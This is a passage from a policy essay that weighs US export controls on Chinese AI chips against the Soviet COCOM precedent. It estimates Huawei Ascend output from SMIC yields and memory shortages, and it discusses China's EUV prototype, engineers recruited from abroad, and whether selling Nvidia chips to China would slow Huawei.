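To see the effect of yield, suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, which has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 143 of these dies.

SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of dies work at the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres), which implies 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, the yield formula applied earlier to Soviet chips gives a yield of 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre die. Epoch AI also assumes that 80 per cent of packages work.

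good dies per wafer: 143 × 35% = 50

chips ready for packaging: 10,000 × 50 ÷ 2 = 250,000 a month

finished accelerators: 250,000 × 80% = 200,000 a month

That would be 2.4 million a year. If only 20 per cent of the dies worked, the total would fall to about 1.4 million. Manufacturers can raise the total by selling chips with the faulty parts switched off.

The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres. Under the same assumptions, each wafer would yield 14 good dies, and the factory would finish only 57,000 accelerators a month. Huawei may therefore have more than tripled the number of accelerators it gets from a wafer by choosing smaller dies for the 950. The smaller dies also help to explain why the 950's rated speed is lower than the 910C's.

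Ten thousand wafers a month is plausible, since Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. But SMIC has customers besides Huawei. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen companies are competing for those production lines, which are also needed for phone chips. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices.

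### The dies from TSMC

Until recently Huawei did not depend on SMIC's yields, because it had nearly three million dies from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, has denied doing business with Huawei.

Those dies could have supplied every Ascend Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Even if half of the 2024 chips also had two dies, and packaging ruined a fifth of all dies, Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million dies. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, so part of the TSMC stock lasted longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

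Output in 2026 is therefore a better test of Chinese factories than those earlier shipments, but an imperfect one, because some of this year's Ascend chips still contain foreign parts.

### The shortage of memory

The most important of those parts is high-bandwidth memory. The 200,000 accelerators in the example would be useless without it, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese producers will supply enough for only about 240,000 Ascends in all of 2026. The imaginary factory would use that up in just over five weeks.

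Huawei has been able to keep making AI chips so far because Chinese companies bought foreign memory before the rules changed. The controls had been widely expected for months when the United States announced them on 2 December 2024, and full compliance was not required until 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total Chinese stock at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Some memory kept arriving afterwards attached to chips that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove it.

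CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace these imports. It plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory Nvidia uses in its Blackwell chips, by the end of 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

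One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 95 per cent chance of working, 66 per cent of the stacks will work. At 85 per cent per layer, only 27 per cent will. So CXMT could be only moderately worse than SK Hynix at each step and still throw away most of its output.

Huawei also has its own memory, HiBL and HiZQ, which Tom's Hardware says it developed with CXMT. Huawei calls both high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is. A purported photograph of the Ascend 950PR, the version of the 950 that uses HiBL, shows the memory sitting too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory. HiBL's bandwidth is also only 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably closer to the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT can already make in large quantities.

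This was a sensible compromise. To answer a question, an AI model first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its stored data for each piece, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first job and saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles the second.

### Estimates of output in 2026

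| Source | Estimate for 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | Adds up the memory available from each source and divides it by what each model needs |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | Huawei's own expected shipments |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | Forecast of CXMT's memory output, assuming no smuggling |
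| Tom's Hardware | 500,000 Cambricon accelerators | The company's target |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips consists of 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. The last number is especially uncertain. Epoch AI derived its smuggling estimates from unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

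This breakdown explains most of the difference between the two outside estimates. Patel and colleagues were nearly right about how many Ascends China's own high-bandwidth memory could support. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei put it into half of its chips. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity.

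Perry World House's figure of 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips appears to cover only the 950PR. Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output for the year at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need about fourteen months to replace the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is equivalent to a million H100s. The 750,000 figure implies two and a half years. Huawei's output is still less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

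Older projections also need care because Huawei's internal targets for 2025 and 2026 counted dies already in stock, not just new production, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced by ComSoc Techblog.

Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened, so it may miss its target. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

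The next two years will be difficult because the stockpile will run out. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, barely above this year's total. More smuggling or more chips with slower memory would raise that figure. If Huawei chooses slower memory, wafer supply will limit its output more, because CXMT can make plenty of that memory but every additional chip still needs two dies from SMIC.

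### The Chinese EUV machine

China has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen completed it in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

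An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machine has to focus it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and take months to make. The Shenzhen team could not obtain comparable mirrors, and Reuters' sources gave this as the main reason its machine lags behind ASML's.

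The light source is another weakness of the Chinese effort. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV source, which the company says contains 90 per cent Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of 250 watts or more. If nothing else changed, a machine that printed 150 wafers an hour at 250 watts would print nine an hour at 15 watts.

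A factory machine needs enough power and must also run day and night for years. According to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, lists long-term stability among the main obstacles, along with the optics and light source. The Shenzhen machine also contains parts salvaged from old ASML equipment and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. Salvage is a reasonable way to build one machine, but ASML expects to deliver about 65 in 2026.

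ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. China should need less time because it knows that the method works and has recruited people who helped to develop it. But the 2028 and 2030 dates are for working chips from China's prototype, which is much easier than supplying machines to factories. South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially useful machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that some announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

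Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October 2026 that China still relies on DUV while its EUV equipment is in research, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026).

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimates that Chinese chip technology is ten to fifteen years behind because China lacks EUV lithography. SMIC's N+3 process arrived only about five years after a TSMC process of similar density, so his estimate fits the gap in lithography machines better than the gap in chips. He also has an incentive to give a high estimate, because it supports his argument that ASML can safely keep selling older equipment to China.

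### Know-how

Chipmakers need expertise as well as machines. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there.

The rule does not apply to most of the world's other chip engineers. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, some of whom worked under false names. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. People who knew the project said it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. ASML can do little to stop them, because European privacy law limits how closely it can track former employees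 and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China.

CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. Patel and colleagues write that it also learned parts of the manufacturing process from its equipment suppliers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research. Suppliers have good reason to teach their customers, because chipmakers are unlikely to buy more machines if they can't use the ones they have.

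American lawmakers now want to restrict this kind of help. The MATCH Act would limit sales of immersion DUV machines and the servicing of those already in China. These machines are the more capable type of DUV and project light through a film of water. Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026. According to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), Fouquet told an American official at a public event that the machines would keep running without ASML's engineers. His evidence, quoted by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), is that other toolmakers have already stopped servicing some equipment and the factories still operate.

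Fouquet has a valuable business to protect. A factory can also keep a machine running without keeping it accurate. SMIC's method depends on lining up several exposures almost perfectly, so even a slight loss of accuracy could reduce its yield. A service ban would therefore probably hurt production of advanced chips more than production of simple ones. ASML would also lose one of its best sources of information about how Chinese factories use its machines.

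Some chipmaking skills cannot be hired or taught in advance. Kristall had the complete logic design for the Kronos chip and still could not make one that worked. An engineer from SK Hynix knows what a good process looks like, but CXMT has different machines and has to find the right settings by making and testing many chips. Starting production while most chips still fail is expensive, but it can help CXMT learn to make fewer bad ones.

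Huawei plans to learn in much the same way. It wants to stack two processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without EUV. It has started with phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. If 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work, then about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies:

70% × 70% = 49%

At the same defect rate, about 12 per cent of dies the size of a large accelerator would work, and little more than 1 per cent of two-layer stacks would. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. China already has packaging firms with experience, and Epoch AI found that the export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers.

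Know-how also spreads between Chinese companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government directed SMIC to license its N+3 process and the one before it to a competitor, Hua Hong. If Hua Hong can make the processes work, controls aimed at SMIC's factories will matter less.

### Slower chips, busier toolmakers

Huawei's own phone chips provide some of the clearest evidence that the controls set it back. In 2020, Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process. The chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart, from a Huawei phone launched five years later, has fewer transistors per square millimetre than N5 allows. Huawei had the money and the designers to keep using the best process available, but it lost access to TSMC's factories.

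This measures the harm to a Chinese customer of TSMC, not how much the controls delayed SMIC, which was already behind TSMC when they began. On that delay, three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They had little obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

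Beijing's negotiating position also suggests that a shortage of memory is limiting China's production of AI chips. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Patel and colleagues, who calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. That figure is too high as an estimate of the production the controls prevented, because it assumes that SMIC would give all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips, and because many Chinese customers would have bought Nvidia chips instead if Washington had lifted its controls altogether.

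The controls have also brought money to Chinese suppliers. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 per cent of it from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Patel and colleagues say Huawei created to copy foreign equipment, raised $2.8 billion.

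Not all of this is due to the controls. The AI boom has filled chip factories almost everywhere, and China was already funding self-sufficiency before the broad American rules of 2022. Much of the money also went abroad. *ASML* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that Chinese companies spent about $13 billion on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 and may have stockpiled more than 300. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of packaging equipment that the controls do not cover, rose from 27 to 45 per cent during 2025.

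The change in who will try Chinese machines is easier to attribute to the controls. ASML had almost the whole Chinese lithography market for nearly thirty years, so its Chinese competitors had few chances to test their machines in a busy factory. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei is now paying lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their equipment. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up this work, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). He too was defending sales, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

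Chinese toolmakers have made some progress with these new customers. Shanghai Micro Electronics' immersion DUV machine passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and went into production in 2026. It is designed for 28-nanometre chips, which TSMC first made in volume in 2011. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) predicts only limited use at first. Yuliangsheng supplies the flagship machine in Huawei's own effort. Stanciuc reports that the machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

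## Where the Soviet precedent holds and where it breaks

Soviet and Chinese engineers both designed machines that their countries' factories struggled to make. People who expect export controls to hold back Chinese AI often reason from this likeness, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Soviet Union could copy Western computer designs.
2. It could not manufacture the copies well or in large numbers.
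3. Export controls contributed to that failure.
4. China resembles the Soviet Union in the respects that matter.
5. Export controls will therefore slow China's AI hardware.

The claim about copying is correct but the least informative, because good design was not evidence of what either country's factories could make. Four students built the Kronos, and Soviet ministries copied whole families of IBM and DEC machines. China is past copying, since Huawei designs its own accelerators.

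Soviet factories could build computers in volume, including nearly 17,000 ES mainframes and more than 115,000 ES personal computers, but they could not make advanced chips on time and with few rejects. SMIC has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Huawei may ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and still supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The claim that export controls contributed to the Kronos's failure is the hardest to establish. Most of the causes were domestic, and nobody has measured how long the embargo delayed Soviet chipmaking. The delay may have been anything up to about four years. The best evidence is indirect. Western tools that got past the embargo seem to have saved Soviet chipmakers about a decade, so the tools it blocked would probably have helped them too.

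The conclusion is modest, since a delay of six months would satisfy it. Huawei is also better evidence for it than the Soviet record, because the company was level with Nvidia in 2019 and is now about five years behind in processing power. The Soviet precedent would be more useful if it could show how large such a delay becomes and how long it lasts. Whether it can depends on how closely China resembles the Soviet Union.

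### Whether China absorbs technology better

Lind and Mastanduno think the most important difference from the Soviet case is in absorption, the ability to put foreign technology to use. Soviet managers risked missing their output quotas if they installed a new process, and factories had few direct links with suppliers in other industries. A 1969 CIA assessment quoted by Merton found that even when the Soviets imported whole plants, their system "delays their introduction and reduces their effectiveness".

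Chinese firms have a much better record. China required many foreign investors to share their technology, and its own companies then improved on it. China now makes about 80 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has a similar share of solar cell exports.

Levin and colleagues are less impressed, arguing that China shares some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems, including weak links between universities and companies. State-owned and part-state-owned companies still accounted for about two-thirds of corporate research spending in 2019, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the research. Levin and colleagues also wrote in April 2023, a few months before Huawei launched a phone with an advanced SMIC processor and almost two years before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model.

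China does waste some of its chips. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller cites media reports that as many as 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been unused. Galeev and Sastry compare the way Chinese companies and local governments stockpile chips to the way Soviet agencies competed for Western computers. Some buyers now wait more than a year for an accelerator, so either the idle chips are now in use or they are in data centres that the leading developers can't use.

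Lind and Mastanduno are probably right that China absorbs technology far better than the Soviet Union did, but that doesn't mean controls matter less. The delay that controls cause is the actual lag minus the lag there would have been without them. Soviet chemical firms could buy Western plants but still lagged, which suggests that Soviet chipmakers would have lagged badly even under free trade. Chinese firms caught up in batteries, solar cells and simpler chips, where they could buy most of the equipment they needed. If they would also have come close in advanced chips without controls, then controls account for most of their current lag.

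Without American pressure on the Dutch government, SMIC would have received its first EUV lithography machine in 2019. Miller thinks it would have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That may be too optimistic, because Intel and Samsung both own EUV machines and neither has kept up with TSMC. But it is still plausible, while a similar prediction about Kristall, the Kiev plant that failed to make the Kronos chip, would not have been.

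A country that absorbs technology well has more to lose when others refuse to sell. It should also recover sooner, because the same skills help its engineers develop substitutes. The embargo on the Soviet Union lasted more than forty years, and in that time Soviet industry did not produce competitive chip tools. Because China absorbs technology better than the Soviet Union did, controls will probably hurt it more at first and lose their effect sooner.

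### From ideas to customers

The two countries also differ at each stage between an idea and a finished product.

| Stage | Soviet Union | China | Controls on China compared with COCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Engineers worked from Western publications | Researchers read the same publications as everyone else and write many of them | Equally weak |
| Circuit design | Skilled, but the largest programmes followed IBM and DEC | Original accelerators, once level with Nvidia's on paper | Weaker |
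| Components | Too few modern processors | Processors from SMIC; much of the fast memory from a foreign stockpile that is running out | Stronger for fast memory, which few firms make |
| Tools | More than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, many of them smuggled | Large legal purchases of older tools; no EUV machines from ASML | Stronger for EUV, weaker for older tools |
| Volume | Under 17,000 ES mainframes in about 25 years | Roughly 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 | Weaker, though Chinese demand is far larger |
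| Customers | Ministries decided what factories made | Companies compete for chips and pay more to get them | Weaker |

Customers may be the most important difference. Kristall earned more from developing the Kronos chip than it could have by selling it. SMIC has fifteen chip designers competing for its advanced production lines, so every improvement in yield gives it more chips to sell at rising prices. It can also practise on phone processors before attempting large accelerators, while Soviet chipmakers had no comparable consumer market to learn from.

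Competition also has drawbacks, because fifteen designers divide a limited supply of wafers and a routine optimised for one company's chip has to be rewritten for another's. The organisations that built their own versions of the Kronos created much the same problem. Galeev and Sastry report growing Chinese interest in a "unified national market", a policy meant to make provincial governments coordinate instead of protecting local firms.

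China also has far better access to foreign-trained engineers. The Soviet Union had a few, most famously Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two Americans who defected and helped found its microelectronics industry. Galeev and Sastry treat them as rare exceptions. Chinese companies have recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC and graduates of universities worldwide. American rules do little to stop this recruitment, which weakens the controls considerably.

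Soviet computers rarely left the Eastern bloc, while China sells electronics worldwide, but this has made little difference for AI chips so far. In July 2025 Miller could find only one announced sale of Huawei accelerators abroad, a deal for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted. Malaysia has since shown new interest, but Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. Exports would matter more if Huawei had chips to spare, because foreign programmers would have a reason to write software for them.

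### Tools that only one company makes

The case for today's controls is strongest where there are few suppliers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the United States is central to networks of technology and finance and can cut rivals off from them. Lind and Mastanduno, who discuss this work, quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be made anywhere without some American tools or design software.

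COCOM rarely had as strong a position as today's controls on chipmaking machines. In the 1980s several American and Japanese firms made machines for printing chips, and Soviet buyers needed only one willing middleman. Today only ASML sells EUV machines. Each weighs 165 tons and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so a smuggler could hardly move one unnoticed. AI chips are much harder to control. Lind and Mastanduno cite an estimate that they usually fit in a shoebox, which makes it possible to smuggle even thousands of them.

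A single supplier also has no rival to follow in breaking an embargo, whereas Toshiba Machine broke the COCOM embargo after learning that French firms already had. Other steps in chipmaking, such as etching, still have several suppliers, so one firm's violation could still lead another to follow.

EUV lithography is a tighter bottleneck than anything COCOM controlled, although SMIC can make fairly advanced processors without it. Controls on EUV will probably matter more each year, because each new generation of chips is harder to make without it.

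Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued on ChinaTalk that AI chips differ from the industries China has mastered. One good reason to agree is how quickly chips improve. A firm that learns to make last year's solar panel can sell it for years, but a firm that learns to make a 2020 accelerator in 2026 has to compete with chips that are many times faster. David Feith adds in a Hudson Institute paper that the American lead in hardware will last only if the United States and its allies keep protecting it. He thinks recent American policy has not protected it adequately.

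### Allies, trade and retaliation

COCOM's members barely traded with their opponent, an advantage that no tool can replace. Marks points out that the Soviet Union largely isolated itself. Stalin kept his bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, and for decades Soviet leaders did not seek open trade. The bloc never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of COCOM countries' trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which have companies that the controls depend on. James Lewis argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* that controls are much easier to evade in such a connected world.

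These governments also disagree about how dangerous China is. A Soviet attack would have devastated West Germany, so even governments that wanted to trade had reason to withhold some technology. The Netherlands faces no comparable threat from China.

The United States can partly compensate for this reluctance by law. It claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and has used that claim to stop companies anywhere from selling China certain chips and tools. In 1982 it similarly extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the order, and the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno expect more such quarrels. But the pipeline dispute is an imperfect guide, because European governments had wanted the pipeline from the start. The Dutch government eventually agreed to restrict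 ASML's sales, though a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that it did so only "under significant duress".

China can also retaliate, which the Soviet Union could not. It produces most of the world's supply of several minerals used in electronics, and has restricted their export in response to American controls. In 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and chip-design software to China. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. McGuire thinks the United States would have the advantage in an escalating trade war, but the reported deal suggests that China has at least enough leverage to make Washington bargain.

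Lind and Mastanduno also warn that lists of controlled goods tend to grow until allies stop enforcing them. The lists grow partly for technical reasons. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno recalls officials worrying that the Soviets could link personal computers to approach the power of a banned supercomputer. That worry tempted officials to ban personal computers too. American officials face the same temptation now that Huawei builds large clusters from weaker chips.

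The historical record is more mixed than this warning suggests. COCOM's list more than tripled by 1952, during the Korean War, but had shrunk by almost half by 1976. American controls on China grew from 2022 to 2024, loosened in January 2026 to allow sales of the H200, and tightened again that November. Lists seem to grow in a crisis and shrink when exporters or diplomats have more influence. For a Chinese company planning a data centre, these reversals may matter as much as the rules.

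Miller has said that even very effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears" of Chinese technology. Lind and Mastanduno quote this as a caution, adding that the gears still turn. Miller thinks the controls have done a lot of good from the American point of view, especially in chipmaking, and Lind and Mastanduno partly agree. In the interview, Mastanduno says controls are worth the effort if the list stays short, although they make only a "modest contribution". Lind thinks they have given the United States some time, which will be valuable only if it invests in its own research and workers. They disagree with Miller mainly about how long the delay is, and the Soviet record can't settle that.

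### Would selling Nvidia chips hold Huawei back?

The embargo had protected the Kronos workstation from foreign competition, and the Kronos lost its last potential customers once they could buy imported personal computers. This is awkward for supporters of chip controls, because it suggests that selling China plenty of Nvidia chips may be the best way to hold Huawei back.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a version of this argument for years. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he told President Trump that it is better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to do without them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 podcast interview that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but his argument could still be right.

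Software is the most persuasive part of the case for sales. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* says that supporters of sales want Chinese programmers to keep using Nvidia's CUDA tools. Every program written for CUDA makes it a little harder to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. If developers can't get Nvidia chips, they have to improve Huawei's software instead. Chinese customers have become less dependent on Nvidia under the controls. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* says that China made 41 per cent of its AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020, while Nvidia's market share fell from over 95 per cent to under 60.

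The American satellite industry is another cautionary case. Lind and Mastanduno report that its share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005, after export rules encouraged foreign companies to avoid American parts. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) notes that the share later recovered to about 50 per cent, mainly for reasons unrelated to export controls. An industry can therefore regain lost market share, but perhaps not all of it.

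The obvious reply is that Nvidia's chips are useful. In the quarter before it stopped shipping to China in November 2026, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, each with the same rated processing power as an H100. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 220,000 a quarter:

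80,000 ÷ 220,000 = 36%

Even these limited sales gave China more than a third as much new computing power as Huawei did in an average quarter. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would equal about eight months of Huawei's production.

Small sales also wouldn't take many customers from Huawei. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* argues that Chinese companies buy all the domestic chips they can get and buy American ones as well. Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's Ascends only if Washington allowed enough sales to end the shortage, which would give Chinese developers most of the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny them.

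Beijing can also decide how much competition Huawei faces. In April 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. Beijing later let some in, but Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) reports that it was accepting fewer and fewer by the time Nvidia stopped selling them there. The last Soviet governments lacked the money to keep funding the Kronos and had little power to protect it from imports, but China's government has both the money and the power. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) adds that Xi Jinping's drive for technological self-reliance began before the chip controls, so lifting them would probably not end it.

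The stop-start sales of 2026 probably weakened the software argument as well. A March opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued that Beijing had little enthusiasm for the H200 because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping. Programmers will commit to CUDA only if they expect to be able to buy Nvidia chips for years, and no American administration can credibly promise that.

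The Kronos is also weaker evidence for the protection argument than it appears. Kristall had failed to make its chip before imported computers became easy to buy, so imports took customers from a product the group couldn't produce in quantity anyway. Huawei already sells everything it makes.

A better version of the argument would combine chip sales with strict controls on chipmaking tools, much as the National Academies panel proposed for the Soviet Union in 1991. Nvidia would then take business from Huawei while SMIC remained short of good tools. But Beijing could refuse the chips, and any it accepted would add to China's computing power.

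How much that computing power matters depends partly on how AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argue that if AI far more capable than people is near, the United States should tighten controls at every level of the supply chain, because rivals would struggle to copy such a system quickly. If progress levels off, long-term market share matters more and the case for selling is stronger. AI has shown little sign of levelling off in 2026. Together with the shortage and Beijing's power to refuse the chips, this makes selling them a poor way to hold China back for now.

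### Chips years behind, models months behind

Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, but China lags much less in AI models than in hardware. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put China's best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best public closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Huawei's chips are about five years behind Nvidia's in processing power.

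Other comparisons give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide. If public tests make Raschka's figure understate the lag to the same degree, the true lag may be closer to six months than three. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

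None of this brings the model lag close to five years, mainly because Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, which they have bought, rented or smuggled. Lind and Mastanduno cite DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that controls are failing to hold China back. R1 is good evidence that talented researchers can do a lot with limited computing power, but it reveals little about the state of Huawei's designs or SMIC's factories.

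Ideas also spread more easily than machines, as they did in the 1980s. A developer can read about a new training method and try it within weeks. The small gap is still puzzling, because American companies have far more computing power. According to 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert finds it "surprising" that closed models did not pull further ahead. He also thinks closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores. His original post, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

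Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI. That prediction fits the record on models better than the record on hardware. Miller found in 2025 that controls had seriously limited Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

He thought a chip shortage might do more to limit how many people could use the models. Once a company has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, but every answer the model gives takes time on a chip. After R1 became popular in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access for the companies that built products on it, presumably because it lacked the computers to serve them all. A country can therefore have excellent models but too few chips to use them throughout its economy.

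The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres should help show how much model quality depends on chips. If the rule takes away most of China's rented computers and Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, quality depends less on computing power than supporters of controls believe. If the gap instead grows to a year or more, access to Nvidia's chips had probably kept it small.
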